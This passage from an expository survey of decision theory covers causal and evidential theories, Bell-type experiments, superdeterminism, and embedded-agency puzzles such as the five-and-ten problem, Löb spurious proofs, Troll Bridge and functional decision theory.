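To compare the theories, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone follow one of them, and asks which would give people the higher average winnings. In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor would be to forecast that someone will take both boxes if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Suppose that people's models are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box. Followers of CDT then always gain x, but they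 lose the large sum more often:

average winnings under CDT − average winnings under EDT = x − z × Δ

So CDT does better if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual payoffs. If the predictor relies only on people's age, sex and education, teaching them a different theory won't affect her forecasts. Δ is then zero, and followers of CDT win 1,000 dollars more. If she reads their brain activity and is 99 per cent accurate whichever theory they follow, Δ is 0.98, and followers of EDT win 979,000 dollars more. Her past record may be equally good in both cases, so we can't tell which theory does better just from knowing that she is usually right.

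A causalist can accept all of this and still take both boxes, because Sjölander's policy-maker intervenes on the theory before the prediction and the agent chooses after it. His measure shows which theory is better to teach people, not what someone should do once the predictor has filled the boxes.

### Interventions in a world with reversible laws

Aram Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter try to explain why interventions make sense in a deterministic world. They start with laws that are reversible as well as deterministic, so one can also calculate the past from the present. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023), they use multibaker maps, which are simple systems with laws of this kind that look random to anyone who sees only their large-scale features. Gaspard's original version imitates a random walk, and Altaner and Vollmer later showed how to imitate many other random processes.

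A variation on the endless row of 0s and 1s shows how this can work. The row still moves one place to the left every second, but now a counter sits on a line of squares. Whenever a 1 passes a certain mark, the counter moves one square right, and whenever a 0 passes, it moves one square left. The row and the counter's position together determine all the counter's future moves. The process is also reversible, because the digit that has just passed the mark shows which way the counter just moved. But someone who sees only the counter, and knows nothing about the digits still to come, can do no better than give each direction a probability of one half.

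For this to work, the digits still to come have to be unrelated to anything visible. The digits that have already passed the mark match the path the counter took. This makes the two directions of time look different even though the law is reversible. If we ran the process backwards, those digits would guide the counter back along its path as if by arrangement. Ebtekar and Hutter describe the same effect with a broken vase, which in reverse behaves much like Elga's uncooking egg.

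Ebtekar and Hutter extend this idea to systems with many interacting parts. If such a system starts in a suitable state, its large-scale behaviour follows a causal diagram in which every arrow runs from earlier to later. An intervention then represents an influence on one part of the system from outside that part.

In the example, suppose the counter is about to move left, and we set its next move to the right. There is a lawful history in which it follows the same path up to that point and then moves right. The only difference before the move is that an unseen digit was a 1 all along instead of a 0, as on Dorr's view. Someone who deletes the equation for the counter's next move therefore doesn't have to think that any law would be broken. She is using a shortcut that gives the right results for everything she can see.

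If our world is like this, people can use interventions to decide whether to take an umbrella even if the laws are deterministic. This would also help explain why natural selection might produce creatures that deliberate in this way. A creature could imagine responding to its situation in one way, then in another, and do whichever leads to the better result. Its deliberation would be a deterministic process, and the response it rejected would never happen. But if other creatures could predict what it would do, selection might favour a different way of deciding.

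The shortcut fails when an agent's winnings depend on details the large-scale model leaves out. Suppose the counter's next move is her choice and she is betting on the digit that drives it. A model of the visible counter has no variable for that digit, so she can't use it to decide whether to hold the digit fixed. If she adds the digit and the rule that connects it to the move, she can suppose a different move only by changing the digit or breaking the rule.

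## Choosing a measurement on entangled particles

Real experiments on entangled particles raise a question like the one the unseen digit raised about the counter. An experimenter chooses what to measure, and unseen features of the particles may help determine the result. The question is whether those features would have been the same if she had chosen a different measurement.

### Two detectors with three settings

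Mermin, in *Quantum Mysteries for Anyone*, describes a device that shows the problem without any quantum theory. A source emits two particles in a joint quantum state that doesn't break down into a separate state for each, which is roughly what "entangled" means. The particles travel to distant detectors, A and B. Each detector has a switch with three settings, and it displays "yes" or "no" when its particle arrives. Nobody can find any connection between the detectors. Quantum mechanics predicts that:

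- when both switches are on the same setting, the readings always agree
- when the switches are on different settings, the readings agree 25 per cent of the time
- each detector, considered alone, displays "yes" half the time, at random

The obvious explanation for the perfect agreement is that the two particles leave the source with identical instructions, such as "yes at 1, yes at 2, no at 3". Two of the eight possible sets of instructions give the same reading at every setting, so the detectors always agree. Each of the other six gives one reading at two settings and the opposite reading at the third. For example, with yes-yes-no, the detectors agree if they are set to 1 and 2, but not if they are set to 1 and 3 or to 2 and 3.

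So every set of instructions produces agreement for at least one of the three pairs of different settings. If experimenters choose among these pairs at random, the readings should agree at least a third of the time, whatever mixture of instructions the source sends out. Quantum mechanics predicts agreement a quarter of the time, and experiments support this prediction. John Bell proved the first result of this kind in 1964.

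It doesn't help to make the instructions chancy. Suppose that at some setting the hidden state gives detector A a chance x of displaying "yes" and detector B a chance y, and that nothing else connects the readings. The chance that they agree is then

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

This equals 1 only if x and y are both 0 or both 1. Perfect agreement therefore turns the chances back into definite instructions.

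### The assumption about the settings

The count assumes that a reading doesn't depend on the distant setting (parameter independence) or, given the hidden state and the settings, on the distant reading (outcome independence). It also assumes statistical independence, which means that the particles' hidden state doesn't vary with the settings that the experimenters choose. If λ is the hidden state and ρ gives the proportion of pairs in each state, then

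ρ(λ | settings) = ρ(λ)

Without statistical independence, instructions can reproduce all the quantum predictions. Suppose the source sends out only the six mixed sets. Among the pairs that experimenters will measure at 1 and 2, a quarter carry instructions that agree at 1 and 2, three eighths at 1 and 3, and three eighths at 2 and 3. The same pattern holds for the other choices of two different settings, so the instructions are least likely to agree at the settings chosen. The readings then agree a quarter of the time on different settings and always on equal ones.

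Causal decision theory (CDT) makes a similar assumption when it holds the past fixed. If the hidden state is part of a dependency hypothesis K, an agent who supposes she chooses different settings must keep the same credences about the hidden state.

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, argues that the likeness is exact. Suppose that Alice chooses measurement A and gets result a, while Bob, far away, chooses B and gets b. Bob's result is outside Alice's influence, so K should settle its chance without any help from her choice or her result. CDT's probability for the two results is then

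P(a, b | A, B) = Σ P(K) × P(a | A, K) × P(b | B, K)

A local hidden-variable model has the same form, with λ in place of K. In such a model, unseen properties of the particles explain the readings, and nothing at one detector affects the other. Bell's theorem shows that no such model can match all the quantum predictions, so an agent who uses these probabilities will judge some bets differently from an agent who uses quantum mechanics.

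### The marble boxes

Cavalcanti turns this into a game. Alice has a long row of numbered boxes in Amsterdam, and Charlie has a matching row in Brisbane. On each box they press either a red or a green button, and the box releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1. For each pair of matching boxes, the host multiplies the two numbers. He then averages the products separately for each combination of colours and calculates

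F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green)

where Alice's colour comes first. If F is more than 2.8, Alice wins a million dollars, and otherwise she gets nothing. She can also refuse to play and take 1,000 dollars.

Write a and b for the numbers on Alice's and Charlie's marbles, with r and g for the colours. If each box already contains one marble of each colour, a single pair of boxes contributes

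a_r(b_r + b_g) + a_g(b_r − b_g)

One of the brackets is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2, and its average can't exceed 2 if the numbers are unrelated to the buttons. But the host says that the boxes predict which buttons people will press and that their maker chose the numbers accordingly. Almost everyone who plays wins. Alice follows CDT, so she holds the numbers fixed, expects F to be at most 2, and takes the $1,000.

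Entangled particles can play the part of the boxes, because quantum mechanics allows F to reach 2√2, or about 2.83. What CDT recommends then depends on how Alice explains the correlations. Cavalcanti considers four accounts:

| Account of the correlations | CDT's probabilities, according to Cavalcanti |
|---|---|
| They have no cause | Those of a local hidden-variable model |
| A measurement affects the distant particle | The quantum ones |
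| The particles' hidden state is correlated with the choice of measurement, as in the marble boxes | Those of a local hidden-variable model |
| The choice of measurement affects the particles' earlier state | The quantum ones |

All four accounts fit the same data, so no run of the experiment will change Alice's credences in them. Cavalcanti argues that if she gives any credence to an account with local hidden-variable probabilities, the host can design a game in which she will bet against quantum mechanics if she follows CDT. If that credence is 0.01, she expects F to be about 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 2.828 = 2.82, so the host only has to set the winning threshold slightly higher than that.

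This last step doesn't work as it stands, because Alice's prize depends on whether F passes the threshold, not on its expected value. With enough boxes, her causal probability of passing any threshold between 2 and 2.82, or one just above 2.82, is about 0.99. Playing is worth about 990,000 dollars to her, so she should play. The host can repair his game by offering her more to leave, such as 995,000 dollars. Under CDT, she should then take the offer, although according to quantum mechanics she is practically certain to win the million if she plays.

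In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) instead object that Cavalcanti's formula leaves out evidence available to Alice. She doesn't control Charlie's buttons, so for her they are part of the state of the world, and under CDT she can treat his presses as evidence about the marbles. This evidence could make a large difference, since a correlation between the marbles and Charlie's buttons alone can raise F above 2.

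### One agent with both switches

Ahmed and Caulton avoid the problem by giving one agent control of both switches. Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, describes the version in Ahmed's book. The agent first sets the detectors to 1 and 2, to 1 and 3, or to 2 and 3. She then bets on the readings:

| | Readings agree | Readings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on "same" | $2 | $0 |
| Bet on "different" | $0 | $1 |

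The readings will agree a quarter of the time, whichever pair of settings she chooses. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), "same" is therefore worth 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 and "different" is worth 0.75 × $1 = $0.75.

Now suppose she believes that the particles carry instructions, and that these are correlated with her choice of settings but unaffected by it. Let p₁₂ be her credence that the instructions agree at 1 and 2, and define p₁₃ and p₂₃ in the same way. CDT uses these credences whatever settings she supposes she chooses. Every set of instructions agrees for at least one pair, so the three credences add up to at least 1. If "max" is the largest of them and "min" the smallest, then

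2 × max + min ≥ p₁₂ + p₁₃ + p₂₃ ≥ 1

and therefore

2 × max ≥ 1 − min

The left side is the value of her best bet on "same", and the right side is that of her best bet on "different". So under CDT, "different" is never the better bet. The two can tie, for example if all three credences are 1/3, but raising the prize for "same" to 2.10 dollars breaks every tie. Under CDT she should then bet on "same", which wins 52.5 cents on average, although "different" would win 75 cents.

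Her credences may change as she deliberates. If she becomes sure that she'll choose 1 and 2, the source described earlier gives her a credence of 0.25 that the instructions agree for that pair and 0.375 for each of the other pairs. Betting "same" at 1 and 3 now looks worth about 79 cents, so she should switch. But once she expects to choose 1 and 3, that pair becomes the least likely to agree. Like the traveller trying to avoid Death, she finds that each choice looks worse once she expects to make it, and "different" never becomes her best bet.

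Ahmed and Caulton apply the argument to two further hypotheses, in which the particles carry no instructions. Instead, a reading is correlated with the distant reading, or with the distant setting, without any causal link. Their argument starts with a simpler bet. Someone sets both switches to 3 and offers the agent, for z dollars, a bet that pays one dollar if the readings agree. Let x be the chance of agreement that CDT tells her to use.

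1. If x is less than 1, choose a price between x and 1. The bet is worth x − z to her, which is negative, so she refuses a bet that she is certain to win.
2. If x is 1 at every setting, and the two readings are causally independent, then each reading must have a chance of 0 or 1 at each setting, as in the earlier calculation.
3. If the readings also don't depend on the distant setting, these chances work exactly like instructions, and she should bet on "same" in the other game.

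They add that the payoffs can be adjusted to make trouble for anyone who gives one of the three hypotheses any credence at all.

### Which chances a causalist should use

Schwarz objects to inferring independent chances from causal independence. In versions of quantum mechanics where measurement collapses the joint state, the collapse is chancy but always gives matching readings when the settings are equal. If the agent set the detectors to 1 and 2, the chance of matching readings would be 1/4. She can use these chances in a version of CDT that uses counterfactuals, and it will recommend "different".

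Ahmed thinks that a causalist needs chances that measure how strongly one event promotes another. Schwarz doubts that such chances exist. Suppose both switches were on 3 and the experiment is over, but the agent hasn't heard the result. For 90 cents she can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the readings agree. Buying the bet doesn't influence the readings. If this lack of influence meant that the chance of agreement was only 1/2 whether or not she bought the bet, the overall chance would also be 1/2, even though the detectors are already displaying matching readings, as they had to with both switches on 3.

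Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, add that the argument contradicts the hypotheses it is about. Someone who thinks the readings are correlated without a cause rejects outcome independence, but step 2 requires her to treat the readings as independent. Step 3 likewise applies parameter independence to someone who rejects it. An evidentialist who accepted both conditions would also bet against the experimental results, so CDT doesn't cause the mistake.

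In a footnote, Ahmed and Caulton admit that their conditions imply one of Bell's inequalities, but they say this needn't conflict with the quantum frequencies if the chances CDT uses vary from run to run, as the chance of finding the million varies from person to person in Newcomb's problem. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's theorem already allows for this variation. If the chances in each run satisfy the inequality, so does any average of them, provided that the settings are independent of whatever makes the chances vary. Ahmed and Caulton's reply therefore works only if the settings are correlated with conditions at the source, which turns the other two hypotheses into the one about instructions.

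Koberinski and colleagues take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the prediction comes from a personality test. But they think CDT should take into account every lawful dependence in nature, including non-causal ones, so they need a reason to ignore the correlation between the agent's choice and the test. They could point out that her personality explains that correlation. Once we know her personality, we learn nothing more about the box from her choice. Bell's theorem rules out this kind of explanation for the quantum correlations, if the settings are independent of the hidden state.

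This defence doesn't apply to the hypothesis about instructions, because there the hidden state does explain the correlations between the readings. Koberinski and colleagues object that another theorem, by Bell, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker, rules out theories in which particles carry a fixed answer for every possible measurement. But instructions for three settings can reproduce every prediction for this device if they are correlated with the choice of settings. An agent who takes that possibility seriously faces a real Newcomb problem. Ahmed and Caulton recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem for the same statistical reason that they recommend "different" here. As Cavalcanti notes, a causalist can refuse both recommendations and say with Lewis that the riches were reserved for the irrational. Her bets would then show how much credence she gives to rival accounts of quantum mechanics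 that no experiment can tell apart.

Ahmed and Caulton concede that their conflict doesn't arise on the many-worlds interpretation. On that view both readings occur, in different branches, so we can't assume in the count that each detector has a single result. If measurements instead affect distant particles, CDT agrees with quantum mechanics, but the effects have to average out so exactly that nobody can use them to send a signal. Muthukrishnan (2025), in *Many Worlds as Anti-Conspiracy Theory*, considers this exact averaging a kind of fine-tuning and argues that many worlds can explain the correlations locally and causally without it. Ahmed and Caulton need only a little credence in the instructions, and none of this makes that irrational.

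### Giving up statistical independence

Bell called the idea that hidden states and measurement choices are correlated "superdeterminism". It is attractive because it could explain the correlations between entangled particles without any influence travelling faster than light. Most physicists find it hard to believe, because experimenters can use almost anything to choose the settings, including radiation from the distant universe, and the hidden states would somehow have to be correlated with every such source.

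The physicist Anton Zeilinger makes a more basic objection, that if experimenters couldn't choose freely what to measure, nature could determine their questions and lead them to a false picture of the world. Palmer replies that experimenters can have free will even if statistical independence fails. In his model, the smallest details of the world get their values only when they are about to influence something larger, rather than at the Big Bang. An experimenter's choice therefore wasn't settled billions of years ago, even though the laws are deterministic. Palmer also suggests that the laws may permit only some states of the world, arranged in a fractal pattern. A state that seems to differ only slightly from the actual one might then be impossible. This would be a problem for Dorr, whose view requires that acts people didn't perform have lawful pasts very close to ours.

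Waegell (2026) considers a different kind of freedom in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*. He defines a theory as superdeterministic if there are situations in which no good method of random selection gives a representative sample. Someone who dealt a shuffled deck into two face-down piles and found all the red cards in one and all the black cards in the other would normally conclude that something was wrong with the way she dealt. In a superdeterministic theory, such a pattern can appear in properties she can't see, even though her method has passed every test on properties she can see. It makes no difference whether she uses a random device or her own free choice, because the theory determines which hidden states she selects.

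For Waegell, an independent choice is one that produces representative samples. Even if Palmer is right that nothing forces the experimenter to choose as she does, her choice would still fail this standard. This standard is also the one that matters for Zeilinger's complaint, since people learn from a random sample only if it resembles the things they didn't select.

### The settings nobody chose

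Waegell argues that if a theory isn't superdeterministic, any hidden state could have occurred with any measurement, so the theory has to give believable results even for measurements that nobody made. A superdeterministic theory doesn't have to.

With the source described earlier, some runs have the agent setting the detectors to 1 and 3. In three eighths of those runs, the particles carried instructions that agree at 1 and 2. So if she had chosen 1 and 2 instead, and the particles had been the same, the readings would have agreed in 37.5 per cent of these runs, rather than the 25 per cent that quantum mechanics predicts. Her model therefore breaks the quantum regularity when she supposes she chose other settings, even though the regularity holds for the settings she does choose. The scientist betting on the laws had the same problem on Lewis's account.

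The trouble with the detectors doesn't depend on determinism. In Elga's problem, the conflict disappeared once the laws gave each option some chance. But even if the agent's choice of setting is chancy, no single mixture of instructions gives 25 per cent agreement for all three pairs of settings. Sandgren and Williamson's rule about unlawful outcomes doesn't help either, because matching readings at settings 1 and 2 break no law, so she has no outcome to leave out. Kment's rule can help only if she gives some credence to the hidden facts ruling out some of her options.

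The hidden state also differs from the contents of Newcomb's opaque box. A friend could look inside that box and tell the agent what was there. Cavalcanti argues that if anyone could know the hidden states of entangled particles, they could use that knowledge to send signals faster than light. So nobody can tell the agent which instructions the particles carry, and she can't set out to prove them wrong.

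Choosing a measurement no longer resembles the deterministic bets if the agent gives no credence to hidden instructions. Her past then contains nothing that settles the readings, so she can hold all of it fixed, accept the quantum chances for every setting and bet on "different". Someone who is certain of determinism can't hold the whole past fixed for the options she doesn't take without supposing that a law is broken.

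## A program that supposes its own code does something else

A program that knows its own code has a harder problem than a person in a deterministic world, who can suppose a different past or a broken law without contradiction. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor (2020) imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. If the robot supposes that it took action Y instead, it has to suppose that A outputs Y on those observations. But a program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers, so the supposed world contradicts logic.

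Taylor calls such a world a logical counterfactual. The robot's code and observations together entail what the robot does, just as the laws and the past entailed the agent's action in the earlier cases.

### Five dollars or ten

In *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant show how this can ruin a very easy decision. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Write A() for what the agent's program outputs and U() for the money it receives. The universe is a one-line program that hands over whatever the agent takes:

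U() := A()

The agent knows both programs. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is also strong enough to reason about programs. It looks for proofs of two statements:

- if A() = 5, then U() = x
- if A() = 10, then U() = y

If the agent finds proofs in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it will always take the 5, even though this rule looks safe.

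The trouble comes from the word "if". In ordinary logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. Let P be the statement "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". Then:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5.
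4. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. PA can prove step 5, because the argument only involves reasoning about the two programs.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P.
8. The agent finds this proof and takes the 5.

Löb's theorem dates from 1955. It states that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

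□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem implies that PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it proves P, although one might have expected it to do so for every statement, including false ones. If P is a contradiction, "if P is provable, then P" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

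A comment on Taylor's post builds a proof like the agent's directly, and the same method works here. Let G be the sentence "if G is provable, then P". (Logicians have a standard way to construct sentences that refer to themselves.) Suppose G is provable. PA can check proofs, so it also proves that G is provable. Combining this with G, it proves P. By step 5, P is true. So if G is provable, then P, which is what G states. PA has therefore proved G, so it also proves that G is provable, and P follows from G.

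Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although nothing in it is false. "If the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the 10, and "If the agent takes the 10, it gets 10" is true as well. Chen's strongly deterministic world had the same problem, since every counterfactual about the raised hand was true there. More thinking won't correct the agent, because its search for proofs led it to take the 5.

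The agent's rule treats the two bills differently, but treating them alike may not fix the problem. Suppose an agent looks for any proofs about what both bills are worth, shortest first, and takes whichever bill they show to be worth more. It will take the 10 here, because it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if someone replaces the universe with a provably equivalent program that is harder to analyse, that proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

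### Keeping the agent from knowing its choice

A real machine can't be certain that its hardware will work, so perhaps it can never be sure what it will do. This uncertainty at least helps an agent that uses conditional probabilities. If its credence that it takes the 10 is zero, its expected winnings given that it takes the 10 are 0/0, as in the scientist's bet on the laws. A small chance of a hardware fault makes the expected winnings defined, but they can still be wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has been damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset. It therefore judges the best action to be bad and keeps avoiding it.

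Programmers could also force the agent to act at random now and then, so that it learns what each option leads to. This often works, but a random act can have different consequences from a deliberate one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might overlook theft that happens only rarely and at random, but wouldn't hire an agent that steals on purpose. From its random thefts, the agent could wrongly conclude that it would still be hired if it stole on purpose.

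Another repair is the "chicken rule", under which the agent immediately takes any option it proves it won't take. With this rule, step 2 of the five-and-ten argument fails. PA easily proves that taking the 10 yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the 10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the 10, and P would be false.

An agent with this rule resembles a device in Ismael (2019), *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. The device is a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa, so no prediction fed to it can be correct. A short deterministic program can do this. An observer can still predict the light correctly if she keeps her prediction to herself.

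This is puzzling if the world is deterministic, because a predictor who knew the laws and the complete state of the past could apparently work out which light will come on and then reveal it. Ismael replies that only the complete state settles which light comes on. In a Newtonian world, we can add something to any list of past events that would change what the device does. The list therefore settles the outcome only if it is complete, and a predictor inside the world can never establish that it is. Under relativity, influences can also reach the device from places the predictor can't yet have information about.

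That reply doesn't help a program that knows its own code, because its output follows from its code and its input, whatever else the universe contains. The other half of Ismael's explanation does apply to such a program. A predictor who must reveal her prediction has to work out what she will predict, and as soon as she does, she has a reason to change it.

She also considers the opposite case, in which a machine is asked "What answer are you about to display?" Any answer it displays will be correct. Ismael thinks decisions are like this. Whatever someone decides, she is right that she is deciding it, so her evidence leaves her free to choose the answer she prefers. In the five-and-ten problem, "I'll take the 5" and "I'll take the 10" would each come true if the agent settled on it. A sensible agent settles on the 10 because it is worth more, but the proof-searching agent settles on whichever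 one it can prove, which is the 5.

The chicken rule has a price of its own, which Demski (2019), in *Troll Bridge*, illustrates with a result he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, 0 if it stays on its side and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge while it is crossing. The troll does this only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the simplest version, this means that the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever option it can prove is better, and stays where it is if it can't prove anything useful. It can then reason as follows:

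1. Suppose that "crossing yields −10" is provable, and that I cross anyway.
2. My code lets me cross only if I have also proved that crossing yields something better.
3. PA has then proved two incompatible results for something I do, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. So if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

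The agent doesn't cross the bridge. Demski objects to its certainty that crossing would cause the explosion, as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't object to the decision itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent. When the agent supposes that it crosses, it concludes that arithmetic is inconsistent, much as the scientist's theory became false, on Lewis's account, when she supposed that she wrote the other conclusion.

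In a version with probabilities, the agent makes a plain mistake. It maximizes expected utility, except that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that exception. The same reasoning makes the agent certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, and it refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility by only a millionth of a point. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop.

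One reader commented that the reasoning seems sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. Demski replies that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to before judging that only a madman would make it. Otherwise, she could reject a good move just because she never plays it.

### Treating the act as a separate part of the world

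Someone looking at the five-and-ten problem from outside can easily solve it by imagining a different output in the universe's program and seeing that taking the 10 yields 10. An agent can do the same by representing its act as a separate node in its world model and using the do-operator to set that node to 10. This blocks the spurious proof, because nothing in the altered model entails that the agent takes the 5.

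Soares and Fallenstein object to this approach in a 2015 conference paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. An accurate model of a computer contains transistors, not a single item called "the act". Somebody has to decide which parts to merge into one node, and it is unclear how to do this if the agent runs on several machines. Merging parts also loses information. Their longer paper gives the example of an agent that might overheat if it chooses an option that takes a lot of computation. The agent may not be able to take this into account if its model no longer contains the transistors.

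They also object that cutting out one act leaves its copies behind. Suppose that two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and each knows that the other is identical. The payoffs to the first program are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Neither act causes the other. So if the first program thinks that the other will cooperate with probability p, causal decision theory (CDT) keeps p the same for both options:

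U(cooperate) = 2p

U(defect) = 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

CDT recommends defecting. The other program does the same, and each gets 1 when they could both have had 2. When evaluating its options, each program considers outcomes in which the same code produces two different outputs. Many causalists accept the recommendation, as they accept taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein think the recommendation is a mistake, because CDT ignores a logical connection between the two programs' acts.

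### Varying the output wherever it is computed

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2018, keeps that connection. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes an FDT agent as choosing what its decision function should output, given that the same function may also be used elsewhere. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) relies on the same idea.

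In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's model has a node for the output of the program, with arrows to both players' acts. If the agent sets the node to "cooperate", both players cooperate and it gets 2. If it sets the node to "defect", both defect and it gets 1. So it cooperates, although it doesn't care about the other player and has no causal influence on it.

The other player need not be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the agent's model represents this correctly, then:

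U(cooperate) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

U(defect) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75 per cent of the time.

Such a model is hard to get. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm in another machine, even if it was written in a different programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also need to know how changing one program's output affects programs that merely resemble that program or rely on a rough model of it. Lewis could suppose that a few neurons fired against the laws while everything afterwards obeyed them. Nobody has found a comparable way to confine a breach of logic. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail, and what happens to other logical statements, if we suppose that A outputs 10 when it actually outputs 5. Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds allow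 such a supposition, but they lack a precise ranking of closeness that could answer this.

Some suppositions of this kind seem to make sense. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Soares and Fallenstein observe that we can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P = NP, and that our reasoning would still seem right after someone had proved that P ≠ NP. But in standard logic everything follows from a falsehood, so logic alone can't be used to separate sensible conclusions from absurd ones.

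They also describe a version of UDT that needs no diagram. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some option leads to each one. In the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, it finds no proof that either option yields 3, then proves that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. It also avoids spurious proofs when it examines its own code. If PA proved that the procedure wouldn't take some option, PA would also prove that this option led to the best outcome, because anything follows from a false supposition. The procedure would then take either that option, contradicting the proof, or another option that PA had also proved would lead to the best outcome.

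But the procedure can go wrong about other programs. Suppose a program can output High, Medium or Low, which yield 3, 2 and 1, and its code always outputs Low. PA proves that the program doesn't output Medium, so PA also proves that if it outputs Medium, the result is 3. If the procedure considers Medium before High, it names Medium as the best option. So the procedure can't define in general what it would be best for a program to do. It also requires certainty about outcomes, and if it used probabilities instead, it would again have to deal with acts with probability zero.

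### Taylor's two alternatives

Taylor doubts that anyone could give a good account of logical counterfactuals, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually leads to a contradiction. She proposes two ways to do without them.

Under the first view, counterfactual nonrealism, there are facts about what the robot does and observes, but none about what would have happened if it had done something else. While the robot is still deciding, it doesn't know which action it will take, so it can compare actions using ordinary "if" statements. Once it has worked out what its code does, every such statement about an action it won't take becomes trivially true. Two agents with different amounts of computing power can therefore disagree about whether an action was good, with no fact to settle the matter. Spurious proofs are also a problem again, because the agent may become sure of its action too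 early.

In the comments, Demski suggests that a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead, and treat them as basic rather than calculating them by division. The agent could then have a sensible expectation about taking the 10 even if it were certain that it wouldn't. Schwarz considered the same move for the scientist's bet. Demski claims this approach can avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, but the source of the sensible expectations still needs explaining.

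Taylor's second proposal is that the robot's source code depends on its policy, the complete rule that links what it observes to what it does. If the robot had taken Y after seeing that its code was A, its policy would have been different. A program can't produce two policies, so its code would have been something else, say B, and it wouldn't have seen A. The supposed world is then coherent. This also blocks the spurious proof, because although the agent can prove that A outputs 5, it believes that its code wouldn't be A if it took the 10.

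In Taylor's original example, the supposed world obeys the same laws of physics. But if the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. When Demski asks about this, Taylor answers that the difference will eventually come down to different initial conditions, random events or laws of physics, or to a difference in which agent one is. Her proposal therefore leaves open the question on which Lewis and Dorr disagree. If the laws are deterministic and stay fixed, the past has to be different, probably more so than Dorr would like. He wanted a past that looked the same until just before the act, but the robot's programmers would have noticed that they were writing a different program.

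Demski's main objection is that such worlds can be a poor guide to action. Suppose an agent has chosen between a left path and a right path many times, and left has always paid 10 and right 5. A world where its code makes it go right despite this experience might be very unlike ours, and going right might pay 100 there. An agent guided by that world would go right and get 5. Taylor replies that it is stranger still to suppose that a program built to maximize its winnings picks the smaller sum, so if the agent goes right, it is easier to believe that it isn't such a program. But Demski's objection is that the supposed world's good or bad features have little to do with the choice the agent faces, not that the world is strange.

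One could keep the supposed code as close as possible to A by adding one exception for this decision. Taylor warns that many edits of this kind are "stupid" and that a troll could punish them. She grants that her theory isn't yet worked out, but thinks it more likely to succeed than an account of logical counterfactuals because it involves no contradiction.

### Recent results about programs and their predictions

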